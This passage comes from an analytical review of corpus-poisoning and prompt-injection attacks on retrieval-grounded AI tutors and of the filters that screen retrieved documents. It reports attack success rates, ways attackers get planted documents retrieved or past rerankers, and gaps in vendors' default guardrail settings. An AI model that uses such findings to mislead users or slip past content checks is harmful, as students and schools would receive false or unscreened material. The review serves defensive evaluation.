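ToxicRAG seems to do nearly as well on Natural Questions with a fifth of the documents, but its corpus was tiny. Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages that the benchmark links to their 100 questions, then added all 100 planted documents, so almost half of the corpus was planted. On average, more than two of the five passages given to the model were planted, although the attacker had written only one for each question.

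MS-MARCO is the fairer test, because planted documents made up only about 1% of that corpus. The retriever returned at least one of them for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The main obstacle to the attack was apparently getting a planted document ranked high enough to be retrieved, since these small models' answers nearly always followed the document once it was.

The exact rates are uncertain because each comes from a single run, and the paper reports both 88% and 71% for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions under what appear to be the same settings. Lu and colleagues also ran PoisonedRAG with only one document per question, and it succeeded just 22% to 46% of the time, so much of the older attack's success depended on planting several documents per question.

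A single document can also mislead larger and newer models. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five one-document attacks on eight models. Success rates against GPT-5.5 ranged from 29% to 91%, depending on the attack and the question set. They were higher against GPT-5.2, at 40% to 99%, and lower against the older GPT-4o, at 25% to 67%. No attack was the strongest against every model, so a developer who tests a tutor with only one attack could badly underestimate the risk.

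These rates may be too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. A model that mentioned the planted claim to reject it would count as fooled. Zou and colleagues used the same measure, and checking the replies by hand lowered GPT-4's figure on Natural Questions only from 97% to 92%. But they had told their models to answer briefly, which left little room to mention a claim and reject it.

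### Honest competition, guesswork and reranking

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured only the first condition, using two collections of 3,633 and 5,183 scientific and medical documents. When the retriever searched by both matching words and similar meaning, one planted document containing the whole question reached the top ten results for 89% of the questions in the smaller collection and all of them in the larger.

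Planted documents usually did not push all the relevant genuine documents out of the top ten results. In the larger collection, the top ten included at least one relevant genuine document for 66% of the questions before the attack, 65% with one planted document and 55% with five. A single planted document therefore usually appears alongside genuine sources, which gives a careful model a chance to detect the conflict.

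The attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the question. Sung and colleagues gave the attacker only some of the words, chosen at random, from each of 162 long questions. When the attacker had two words, at least one of five planted documents reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the questions. With four words, this rose to 89.5%. Rewording the questions gave limited protection in Zou and colleagues' tests, where the black-box attack still succeeded on 79% to 93% of questions that a model had paraphrased.

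Students' questions are often easy to guess, since syllabuses and past exam papers are public and thousands of students ask about the same topics. But a student mid-chat may type only "why?", and a tutor built like LearnLM-Tutor uses the last few messages together as its search query. An attacker can't predict that query exactly, but it will probably contain the topic's main terms.

Many products also have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17% when they added chunking and reranking. They explain that chunking can separate the part of a document that matches the question from the part that makes the false claim, and that rerankers rank passages higher when they make sense on their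 own and answer the question directly.

This explanation doesn't fully account for such a large drop. Zou and colleagues' false passages answer the question directly, and they were meant to be only about 30 words long, short enough to fit whole into the larger chunks that Nie and colleagues used. Counting on the protection would be unwise until other teams have repeated the result. It also disappears when the attacker prepares for it. Nie and colleagues designed an attack with chunking and reranking in mind, using publicly available models similar to the target's, and it succeeded on more than 88% of the questions in the same full system.

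### False answers and forbidden ones

Nearly all of these success rates are for false answers to short factual questions. Zou and colleagues chose such questions because they are easy to score, and treat getting past a model's refusals as a separate goal. Lu and colleagues also say that ToxicRAG doesn't target refusals. A tutor that gives the wrong year for a treaty has failed the student but may not have broken any rule about dangerous or biased content.

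Researchers have measured policy violations from planted documents less often. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they damage accuracy, privacy or fairness. It puts attacks that bypass safety rules in the accuracy group, along with those that cause ordinary errors, and describes only a few safety bypasses.

The success rates for false answers can't be applied directly to harmful questions, because the planted document also has to overcome a refusal. A question about a film's cast wouldn't normally prompt one. RAG-Safety-Bench found that models often answered harmful questions when an article contained the necessary information, but it put the article directly into the prompt. An outsider would also have to get the retriever to select the article, and would presumably succeed less often.

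An outsider's planted page also has no effect until a student asks about its subject, and students ask about elections, historical figures and which calculator to buy more often than they ask about weapons. The policy violation an outsider is most likely to cause is therefore probably a slanted opinion or a disguised advertisement in the answer to an innocent question. The experiments with PoisonedRAG, ToxicRAG and DenialRAG didn't test for this, because their questions had a single correct answer.

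### How open is a tutor's corpus?

In all the experiments in this section, the researchers built the systems themselves and let the attacker write to the corpus. Lu and colleagues leave open whether real products would allow this. For a tutor, that depends mainly on where its passages come from.

| Collection | Who can add or change a passage | What stands in an outsider's way |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed textbook or lecture transcripts | The publisher or the teacher | The outsider needs a stolen account, or has to corrupt the material before the school adopts it |
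| Shared course folder or class wiki | Anyone with editing rights, often including students | The outsider needs those rights, but may then face few competing passages |
| Open wiki | Almost anyone | Volunteers remove bad edits, and popular topics have many good passages |
| Public web | Anyone who can publish a page | The page has to outrank many others in a search engine whose workings the outsider doesn't know |

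A closed textbook collection is the safest of these by a wide margin. Outsiders had almost no way to add text to HallMate's collection, so the attacks in this section would have failed at the first step. The main remaining risk is an error or planted passage that was already in the material when the school chose it.

Volunteers can't fully protect open wikis from attackers. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Volunteers may remove a false edit within the hour, but a tutor that copied the page in the meantime will keep using the false version until it copies the page again.

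Anyone can publish on the open web, but getting a page ranked highly is harder there than in the experiments. A commercial search engine can also consider a site's reputation, so a new page that closely matches a question won't necessarily appear near the top. An outsider has a better chance with obscure questions, because there are few good pages to outrank.

Shared folders probably deserve more attention from schools than they get. ToxicRAG's smallest corpora, with 115 to 200 honest passages, are too small to model the web realistically but are about the size of one course's notes. In a folder that size, perhaps two passages cover a given topic, so if a tutor retrieves five, the other three could be almost anything else on the subject. A classmate might add a bad page as a joke, and unless the folder records who added what, the teacher will struggle to trace a wrong answer to its source.

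## How is grounding material filtered?

A person or a program can check a document at four points before a tutor answers from it: when someone chooses it as a source, when software uploads and indexes it, when the retriever returns one of its chunks, and when software puts that chunk in a prompt. If a pupil adds revision notes on the French Revolution to a shared course folder, the school or the tutor's developer could stop a bad page at any of these points. But different information is available at each point, so a problem that is easy to find at one may be impossible to find at another.

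### From the choice of source to the finished prompt

A school can limit a tutor to approved websites, licensed textbooks or material that a teacher has reviewed. A reviewer can consider facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and may notice a false date that a filter for dangerous content would let through. Jurenka and colleagues describe teacher-curated content as a way to make a tutor more trustworthy. For systems that search more widely, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends allowing only approved sites or data sources where feasible.

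Reviewing a source may take days, but students don't have to wait for it. However, approval covers only what the reviewer read. A website can change the following week, and a reviewer who skims a long book can miss a bad page. To detect later changes, software can store a fingerprint of the approved file (a short code computed from its contents) and compare it with the fingerprint of each new copy.

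When the software uploads and indexes the notes, it has the whole file and usually has time to run several slow checks and hold anything suspicious for a teacher. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications using Amazon Bedrock* describes such a sequence for personal data, in which software removes private details and verifies the result before the document becomes searchable. But an upload check can't account for students' later questions, and it uses only the rules in force when it runs. If the developer improves the filter in March, the software has to scan January's documents again to apply the new rules to them.

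At retrieval, a filter can examine a chunk together with the student's question and drop only that chunk. However, the chunk may lack context, such as when it contains Marat's call for executions but not the next sentence, in which the textbook condemns it. The check also has to run for every question. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* says that Amazon Bedrock, its service for building on language models, returns up to five chunks by default, so a tutor built on it would often have five passages to check. As a rough guide to the delay, an unsigned wiki page, *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails*, gives about 0.1 seconds for one check and 0.5 seconds for five different checks run in parallel. Looking up a label stored at upload would be faster, but the label can't reflect the question.

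A check on the finished prompt can find harm that comes from combining passages, such as two that each give half of a dangerous procedure. But it is harder to do well. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that an attacker's text can closely resemble a developer's own instructions, so the filter needs markers to separate them. The text is also longest at this stage, and the student has to wait while it is checked. Bedrock runs its checks in parallel to reduce the delay, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If a check blocks the input, the student gets a preset message instead of an answer, even if only one chunk was bad.

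### What the filters look for

Filtering by age needs a finer scale than filtering out banned content, because a description of the guillotine that suits 15-year-olds may upset seven-year-olds. A developer can give each chunk an age rating at upload and, at retrieval, compare that rating with the student's age.

Each chunk can also carry a record of its document's origin. Bedrock lets developers attach fields to documents and search only the documents whose fields have certain values. A school could use this to exclude pages that no teacher has approved, as long as pupils can't edit the approval field.

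Filters for hidden instructions check for text addressed to the model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a set of classifiers for its Foundry service, includes one for documents. Its categories cover commands to falsify information, take data, defraud the user or change the system's rules, as well as role-play, meaning instructions for the model to adopt another persona. An instruction for pupils to solve an equation fits none of these categories, but a history exercise that calls for an answer in the voice of Robespierre might fit role-play. A teacher should test the filter on exercises like this before relying on it.

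Finding text that a human reader can't see requires checking the file itself. White text on a white page looks blank to a teacher, but the software that extracts the words usually ignores their colour. A program can make an image of each page, read the visible words from it, and compare them with the extracted text. Differences can have harmless causes, such as picture descriptions for blind readers or the invisible character that Persian uses to control how letters join. Deleting all invisible text would damage some legitimate documents, so it is better to show the hidden passages to a reviewer.

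### Why a transcript is not enough for a video

A filter that examines only a video's transcript can't detect what is shown but not spoken, such as a chemistry demonstrator silently mixing two substances or a slide displaying a slur that nobody reads aloud. The transcript can also be ambiguous, since "this" in "now add this" could refer to water or to something dangerous. A better text classifier wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the images.

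How much this matters depends on what the model receives. HallMate received only a lecture's transcript, so the images could not directly affect its answers, although a student who followed its recommendation of another lecture would see the images there. A tutor that processes the video itself also uses the images as grounding material, and a transcript filter would not check them.

A developer can check a video's images by sampling frames, classifying them and reading any words on screen. A ten-minute video sampled once a second gives 600 frames, so this work should be done when the video is uploaded. Sampling can miss something that appears briefly, and a single frame may not show what a sequence of actions teaches. Text and image checks can have separate settings, as in Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, so a developer who turns on only the text check leaves the images unscreened.

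### Keywords, classifiers and language models

Keyword rules are the fastest filters and the easiest to explain. They search for listed words or patterns and suit fixed items, such as a banned web address. They can't distinguish a threat to kill someone from a sentence about who killed Marat, and they miss harmful text that uses none of the listed words. Adding misspellings and slang lengthens the list, but the rules still can't take context into account.

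A classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise harmful passages with new wording. NVIDIA describes using Meta's Llama Guard to scan retrieved material and the finished answer for categories such as violence and hate. Developers choose which categories a classifier detects, so a classifier for hate may miss a false date or an advertisement. Chu and colleagues found that harmless text around a harmful passage can also make a classifier less effective.

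Using a general language model as a judge is more flexible, because the developer can describe the rule in ordinary words. Bedrock's "denied topics" work this way. AWS recommends a specific definition of up to 1,000 characters and five sample prompts that show the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. It warns that vague definitions block legitimate material, which can lead teams to weaken the filter or turn it off. For a history tutor, "no encouragement of violence against living people" would be a better definition than "no political violence", because it would allow material about the Terror.

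A language-model judge is slower than a keyword search and can judge similar passages differently. It also has to read the suspect document, so instructions hidden there might influence its decision. Jurenka and colleagues used language models to flag risky messages in LearnLM-Tutor's training data, and people then reviewed every flagged message. A school could do the same with uploads, but people who review only flagged items will not find what the model missed.

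### Reject the document or drop the chunk?

When a check flags a document, the system can reject the document, drop one chunk, remove a passage, or allow only some tasks. Rejection gives the uploader a clear result and a chance to replace the file, but the class may lose a good chapter because of one page. Dropping a chunk keeps the rest, though the tutor may then answer from an incomplete source. Removing a passage is more precise but can change the meaning, for instance if it deletes a quotation but leaves the author's reply to it.

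Limiting the tasks a tutor can perform suits material such as the fascist pamphlet discussed earlier, which a tutor can explain but should not make more persuasive. The system must therefore be able to flag material without blocking it. AWS's detect mode returns scores and lets the request continue, and Microsoft's filter can add a label without blocking. In both cases, the developer has to write the rules that use these results, such as a rule that allows the tutor to summarize a flagged page but not extend it.

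The choice of unit strongly affects how many acceptable documents the system rejects. Suppose each chunk of an acceptable document has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm rejects the document. A document of 50 chunks then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of passing, so the system rejects about 39% of such documents.

The next table compares this rule with two others. The last column applies to a case where one of the 50 chunks is bad and the filter detects a bad chunk 90% of the time. All figures are invented for illustration.

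| Rule | Acceptable document | Document with one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm rejects the document | Rejected 39% of the time | Rejected 94% of the time |
| Two alarms reject the document | Rejected 9% of the time | Rejected 36% of the time |
| Each alarm drops only its own chunk | Loses half a chunk on average | Loses the bad chunk 90% of the time |

Requiring two alarms saves many good documents from rejection but lets through most documents with a single bad chunk. Dropping only the flagged chunks does much better on these figures, provided that each chunk's safety doesn't depend on the others. It would be a poor response to a document whose author had clearly planted hidden instructions, because the rest of the file would be suspect too. One alarm could instead send the document to a teacher, but at these rates the teacher would have to review 39 of every 100 good documents.

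If false alarms were independent, the false positive rate per chunk would have to be about 0.02% to keep wrongful rejections of 50-chunk documents down to 1% under the one-alarm rule. In practice, false alarms cluster. A filter that wrongly flags descriptions of executions may flag ten chunks of one book on the Terror and none in ten books on algebra. At the same rate per chunk, clustering would reduce the number of documents wrongly rejected, but history teachers would lose far more than their share.

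By the same calculation, if a retriever returns five acceptable chunks for a live request and any false alarm blocks it, about 5% of ordinary questions get no answer. TrueFoundry's filter, which is built on Prompt Shields, handles long prompts in a similar way. It splits the prompt into pieces, scans up to ten at a time and blocks the whole request if any piece appears to contain an attack. Prompt Shields gives no severity score, so the filter can't use a higher threshold to ignore weak alarms.

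### Which services check retrieved passages by default?

Products based on LearnLM-Tutor filtered the lesson as well as the students' messages and the tutor's answers. Jurenka and colleagues don't explain what the lesson filter looked for, whether it ran at upload or for each question, or what happened to a lesson that failed.

On Amazon Bedrock, a developer has to create a guardrail and attach it to the request. For Bedrock's managed document collections, the guardrail checks the question and the retrieved chunks together before the model receives them, according to HKU SPACE's repost of an AWS article, *Introducing guardrails in Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Bedrock does not support guardrails on the models that embed or rerank documents, so a developer who wants to check documents at upload has to add a separate check.

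When a developer's own software assembles the prompt and calls the model directly, what gets filtered can depend on markers called input tags. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that, without tags, the guardrail checks the whole prompt for harmful content but not for prompt attacks. If the developer tags part of the prompt, the guardrail checks only that part. So a developer who tags only the student's question, to turn on attack detection, also stops the guardrail from checking retrieved passages for harmful content.

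In its instructions on tags, AWS suggests leaving search results from trusted sources out of the check to save time and money. In its security guidance, however, AWS describes retrieved content as the input developers most often forget to check, and recommends screening all of it for attacks. Skipping the check may be reasonable for a licensed textbook that the supplier has already screened, but it would be a mistake for a folder that pupils can edit. HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, another repost from AWS, tells developers to tag retrieved material as user input so that the attack filter examines it.

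Microsoft's documentation for the older version of Foundry describes a similar gap. By default, the service checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The check for attacks in documents is optional and works only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends. The default checks would apparently miss a lesson placed in the system message. The *Diff Insight Report* (2024), an automatic record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows the default for the document check changing from on to off in November 2024. The newer documentation also tells developers to enable the document check themselves.

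When the software assembles the prompt, Microsoft's Spotlighting feature can encode documents in base-64, which represents data as letters and digits, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. It doesn't remove any content. The encoded text uses more tokens, which can push a long document over the size limit. Spotlighting is also off by default.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library, has checks specifically for retrieved passages, called retrieval rails. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, they can reject a passage or alter it, for example by masking private data. But the developer has to include them in the configuration, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* notes that checks on users' messages and on answers are the most common. In Red Hat's version of the service, the function that generates answers checks the input and output. Developers can send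 retrieved material to a separate checking function, according to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*.

Focusing on what students type suits a tutor with a vetted curriculum better than one that reads a shared folder. *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* analysed more than 8,000 student conversations with a mathematics tutor built on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. The model rarely wrote anything inappropriate, and the study recommended that designers moderate students' messages.

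### What English schools should expect from suppliers

In *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England, the UK Department for Education expects any product that learners use to include filtering. The filter should work throughout a conversation and adjust to the user's age and needs. It should also take account of context and cover images, several languages, common misspellings and abbreviations. A keyword list alone could hardly meet these requirements, and if the product shows videos, filtering only their transcripts couldn't meet the requirement to cover images.

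The previous version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), had also allowed schools to use a separate filter on top of the product. Requiring a built-in filter makes sense for grounded tutors because a school's internet filter can block websites but usually can't inspect a prompt assembled on the supplier's servers. Schools still have to maintain their ordinary filters, and schools in England should check them at least once a year, according to *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026).

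The standards on filtering and security contain no separate rule for source documents. They require protection against users who try to get round the rules and against unauthorised changes to the product, but a pupil with permission to edit a course folder can add hostile material without doing either. The general duty to prevent access to harmful content still applies if the tutor repeats what the pupil added. The standards also require safe operation under adversarial attack, which could reasonably include hidden instructions. But a supplier could test only what students type and still believe it had met every requirement.

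The supplier that works directly with the school is responsible for meeting the standards, even when another company has to do part of the work. AWS's *Prompt injection security* tells customers to protect their own applications, so a supplier that builds a tutor on Bedrock can't assume that Amazon has screened the lessons. A school should ask the supplier which of the four points it checks.

Some tutors may also have duties under the Online Safety Act, the UK law on illegal and harmful online content. The department says the Act covers generative AI services that search live websites to provide results or let users share content with one another. The Act could therefore cover a tutor that searches the web or lets pupils share notebooks, but might not cover one that answers only from a fixed textbook.

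The department also expects a product to explain to the user when it has blocked harmful content, and to alert staff when someone tries to access it. For a grounded tutor, an alert should identify the source as well as the student. Otherwise a student who asks an innocent question about 1789 could come under suspicion because of a page that a classmate added to the folder. The standards call for suppliers to record prompts and responses but don't mention the retrieved passages. Staff would need those passages to find the page and remove it.

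## How well do the filters work, and what do they block by mistake?

A filter can fail by letting hostile material through or by blocking good material. It can avoid the first failure by blocking everything, or the second by blocking nothing. A test is therefore informative only if it measures both kinds of failure, but researchers have often measured only one.

### Guardrails that read documents along with the question

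Many guardrails are language models, so retrieved documents might influence them as they influence the model that answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss, a general model instructed to act as a guardrail.

The team collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and had the guardrails label each one twice, first alone and then together with five Wikipedia passages. BM25 chose the passages, as in An and colleagues' experiment. The query is equally harmful in both cases, so the label should stay the same. She and colleagues call a change of label a flip and define the flip rate as

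flip rate = number of items whose label changes when documents are added ÷ number of items.

The flip rate measures consistency, not accuracy, so a guardrail that labelled every query safe would have a flip rate of zero. The researchers therefore also counted how many flips turned a right judgement into a wrong one.

Adding the passages changed a guardrail's label for 10.9% of the queries on average, with rates ranging from 3% to 24% across the five guardrails. On average, 72% of a guardrail's changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with the highest rate of changes, about nine in ten of which were errors. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, the passages would cause it to miss about 216 that it would otherwise catch, and to catch about 24 more. Averaged over all five guardrails, the share of harmful queries missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

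She and colleagues treat all the passages as harmless, although An and colleagues retrieved passages in much the same way and found a harmful one in about one in 20 sets. Even so, a guardrail should still label a harmful query "unsafe" when the passage attached to it is also harmful.

Some guardrails check answers instead of questions. The researchers gathered 54,179 answers from eight models and had the guardrails judge each one with and without the passages in view. Adding the passages flipped 8.4% of judgements on average, with a range of 5% to 15%. The answers had no existing labels, so the researchers read a sample of 150 flips and found that 64% were from right to wrong. The share was 80% for Llama Guard 4 and 33% for Llama Guard 3, whose flips were mostly corrections. The smaller GPT-oss model was the second most consistent guardrail for questions but the least consistent for answers,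 so developers can't assume that a guardrail that is consistent at one job will be consistent at the other.

A single passage caused many of the flips, and adding more made only a modest difference. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, sometimes more than relevant ones. In contrast, Nawal and colleagues found that unrelated pages barely weakened refusals in models that answer questions.

The pattern reversed when the team used 1,569 safe queries that sound dangerous. The guardrails changed their verdicts on about 14% of them, but only a third of those changes were errors, and overall the passages reduced the number of queries wrongly blocked. Encyclopedia text apparently pushes guardrails towards the label "safe" whatever the query. The team suggests that guardrails may associate informative prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated, but it did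 not test either explanation. In a school, a guardrail could therefore seem to improve when documents are added, because teachers would see fewer safe questions blocked but wouldn't see the additional unsafe ones it let through.

The team tried two remedies, and neither helped much. Having the larger GPT-oss model reason at length before judging cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers, but the researchers consider the extra time and computing impractical. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five when they judged questions and for all five when they judged answers, but it raised the proportion of question flips that were errors for four of the five.

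The guardrails in this experiment judged a question or an answer with documents also in their context. The results support giving a question filter only the question and checking the documents separately, although separate checks can't detect harm that arises only from combining the question with the documents. The experiment doesn't measure how well a filter built for documents would detect a bad one.

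### Harmful text inside a longer document

Harmless text can also surround a harmful passage in the same document. Chu and colleagues tested four guardrails on 94 hateful texts, either alone or mixed with a larger amount of ordinary news writing. They then asked nine models to translate whatever the guardrails let through.

The next table gives the percentage of texts that ended in a harmful translation with Qwen3 as the model. Qwen3 rarely refused, so its figures are close to the share of harmful texts each guardrail missed. In the last column, the guardrail checked the mixed text in segments of up to 300 words instead of all at once.

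| Guardrail | Harmful text alone | Mixed text, checked whole | Mixed text, checked in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The three versions of Llama Guard caught nearly all harmful text when it stood alone but missed most of it when it was a small part of a longer text. Chu and colleagues report that detection fell by at least 0.25 for all four guardrails, but their figures don't support this for the Moderation API. If it had missed an extra quarter of the texts, Qwen3 would have translated nearly all of that quarter, yet its rate of harmful translations rose only to 5.3%.

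The Moderation API had an advantage, however, because Chu and colleagues had used it to choose the harmful texts, which guaranteed its perfect score on the unmixed ones. Its good results on the mixed texts are more meaningful, but it might have done worse on texts chosen by another classifier. All 94 texts were hate speech, so the experiment can't show whether the guardrails would do as well with dangerous instructions.

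Checking texts in segments helped every guardrail, and it helped Llama Guard 3 the most. A textbook chapter with one bad page resembles the mixed texts, so a developer who sends whole chapters to a guardrail could miss most such pages. But Chu and colleagues tested no harmless documents, so they have no false positive rate for either method. False alarms add up over the segments of a long book.

### A benchmark built for tutors

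*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) measures both how often defenses miss attacks and how often they block legitimate messages. Its benchmark for a programming tutor contains 480 invented student messages in English and Brazilian Portuguese. In 369 of them, the student tries to override the tutor's rules, usually to get a complete solution to an exercise. The other 111 are legitimate messages, such as requests for a hint or questions about an error message.

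His defence is a pipeline that searches messages for suspicious wording, marks the student's text as separate from the tutor's instructions, and checks the form of the output. He compared it with Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects injected instructions, and with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, set up so that GPT-4.1 judged each message. He also tested both tools at other settings. The table combines these results.

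| Filter | Attacks let through | Legitimate messages blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious wording only | 69.65% | 0% | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Maiorano's full pipeline | 46.34% | 0% | 0.0025 seconds |
| Prompt Guard, main setting | 38.48% | 3.60% | 0.07 seconds |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold | 40.65% | 0% | About 0.07 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, main setting | 0% | 16.22% | 1.5 seconds |
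| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 2.44% | 0% | About 1.7 seconds |

The main settings suggest a trade-off between stopping attacks and letting legitimate messages through. NeMo stopped every attack but blocked about one legitimate message in six, while Maiorano's pipeline blocked no legitimate messages but let nearly half the attacks through. Maiorano concludes that a school has to choose between security, ease of use and speed.

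The other settings weaken that conclusion. On its permissive setting, NeMo blocked no legitimate messages and let through only 2.44% of the attacks. With a higher threshold, Prompt Guard also blocked no legitimate messages and let through fewer attacks than Maiorano's pipeline, although Maiorano writes that it could not match the pipeline's result. The pipeline's remaining advantages are speed and cost. NeMo's calls to GPT-4.1 cost $12.50 per 1,000 messages, and a delay of over a second is noticeable in a chat. That delay wouldn't matter for a document that software checks once, at upload.

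The permissive settings may look better than they are. Trying many settings on the same messages and picking the best tends to overstate how well it works, and the test had only 111 legitimate messages. Prompt Guard's 3.60% is four of those messages, and NeMo's 16.22% is 18. By Maiorano's calculation, even a filter that blocked none of the 111 could have an actual false positive rate of up to 2.67%. At that rate, a tutor that received 10,000 legitimate questions a week would block 267 of them.

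Error rates also varied with the voice and language of the message. NeMo's main setting blocked six of the 21 legitimate messages written in the voice of a curious beginner, but only one of the 22 written in the voice of a security tester. These samples are small, but if the pattern is real, the filter most often blocks the students who most need to ask questions. Maiorano's pipeline let through 25.1% of the attacks in English but 73.5% of those in Portuguese, because many of its wording rules had no Portuguese equivalent. A school that teaches in several languages should ask for separate figures for each language.

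When Maiorano sent on the 171 attacks that his pipeline had missed, the model provider's own filter stopped 71, and the tutor, which was instructed to teach rather than hand out answers, refused or redirected the other 100. An automatic check found no leaked code in the replies, though Maiorano warns that it could miss subtle leaks. The 46.34% therefore measures only one layer of defence, and far fewer attacks succeeded than passed that layer.

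### Are attacks through documents a separate problem?

Maiorano gives three reasons for leaving out attacks that arrive through retrieved documents or uploaded files: tutors mainly process what students write, they usually retrieve from trusted collections such as textbooks, and attacks through documents need different detection methods.

The claim about what tutors process describes Maiorano's own product better than the field. Students can now upload files to widely used study tools, and some of these tools answer almost entirely from those files. Even his programming tutor reads code that students submit, which they may have copied, comments included, from a stranger's website. How often a tutor reads outside material is also a poor measure of the risk, because one hostile file in a class notebook can affect every pupil who uses the notebook.

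The point about trusted collections is sound for a collection like HallMate's, but not for a folder that pupils can edit or a notebook shared by someone outside the school. A developer who relies on this reason has to make sure that the collection stays closed.

Maiorano is right that documents need other methods, such as keeping a record of where each file came from. This is a good reason to run a separate experiment, which he lists among his next steps, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A school therefore can't use his results to estimate how many hostile documents any of these filters would catch. The false positive rates don't apply to documents either, because a short question about a programming loop has little in common with a chapter on the slave trade.

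### Lessons that look like harmful material

Good lessons on some subjects contain the material that content filters are designed to detect. A chapter on the Rwandan genocide quotes the radio broadcasts that called Tutsi people cockroaches, because pupils need them to understand how the killing spread. A unit on propaganda has to reprint examples of it. A drugs lesson names the substances and describes their effects, and a sexual health page names body parts and explains how to use a condom. Chemistry pupils learn which substances react violently so that they can avoid mixing them.

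Filters for hidden instructions also have trouble with some lessons, such as a computing lesson on prompt injection that quotes attacks as examples.

A pupil can tell when a filter wrongly blocks a question, but not when it wrongly removes a document, because the tutor still answers from whatever is left. A pupil who asks about the genocide might get dates and death tolls without any of the testimony or the broadcasts, and neither the pupil nor the teacher would know that the filter had removed the chapter. A pupil who gets no answer about sexual health or drugs may ask a search engine or a friend, and find something less reliable than the page the filter removed.

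Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, built a guardrail for school-age users that relies partly on a list of words and phrases. They ranked these by how much more often each appeared in unsafe messages than in safe ones. "Commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex" all scored high, but pupils also use these phrases to ask what happens to teenagers who break the law, or how hate speech differs from free speech. The team removed such phrases from the list or gave them less weight, and cut about 20,000 candidates down to 350 that block a message outright.

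For other messages, a classifier estimates the probability of harm. The guardrail blocks messages that score above 0.92 and lets those at 0.04 or below through unchanged. Messages in between go to the tutor with extra instructions for answering safely on that subject, such as bullying or dangerous substances. The same method could let a tutor use source documents, such as a chapter on drugs, with added guidance instead of losing them, but Fei and colleagues tested it only on what students type.

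Fei and colleagues report their guardrail's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages flagged, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 1,000 messages from their own educational data set, their guardrail scored 0.852, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 0.736 and Llama Guard 4 0.651. A school can't work out from an F1 score how many harmless questions a filter blocks, because misses and false alarms both lower it. The score is even less informative about false alarms on EduGuardBench, another of their tests, because they describe all 801 of its prompts as harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

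The scores also depend on who decides what counts as harmful. Fei and colleagues' examples of unsafe messages include a request to explain human reproduction in detail and in everyday language for a biology assignment. Many biology teachers would consider that a reasonable question and blocking it an error, but the researchers count blocking it as a success. In another example, a student asks for urban horror stories, and the protected model warns about anxiety and poor sleep instead of telling one. The researchers say they deliberately set a stricter standard for schoolchildren, which general tests penalise as over-blocking. They also concede that their check on answers may block harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. A school that buys such a filter accepts its makers' view of what children may read, so it should look at examples of blocked material as well as scores.

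### How much harder is sensitive material?

The same filter can look excellent or poor depending on which harmless prompts it is tested on. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports the share of harmful prompts that a guardrail blocks minus the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. With ordinary harmless prompts, the difference was 87 percentage points for one text guardrail and 80 for another. With harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, it fell to 22 for the first and 71 for the second. A school that tests two such products only on algebra worksheets would probably not notice that one is much worse until its history department uses them.

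Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested ChatGPT through a child's account with parental controls on. They found that it commonly blocked harmless educational requests close to sensitive subjects, including anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted slurs, and advice on how not to get hacked. It over-blocked most when a request contained keywords linked to a forbidden category, even if the request was clearly educational. The controls did not tell parents about these refusals, so parents would not have known to help.

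The test covered a whole product, so the refusals could have come from the model itself or a separate filter. Another language model wrote the initial prompts, and real children may phrase things differently. Still, the subjects are ones a teacher would predict, and a document filter that reacts to the same keywords would probably make the same mistakes with textbooks.

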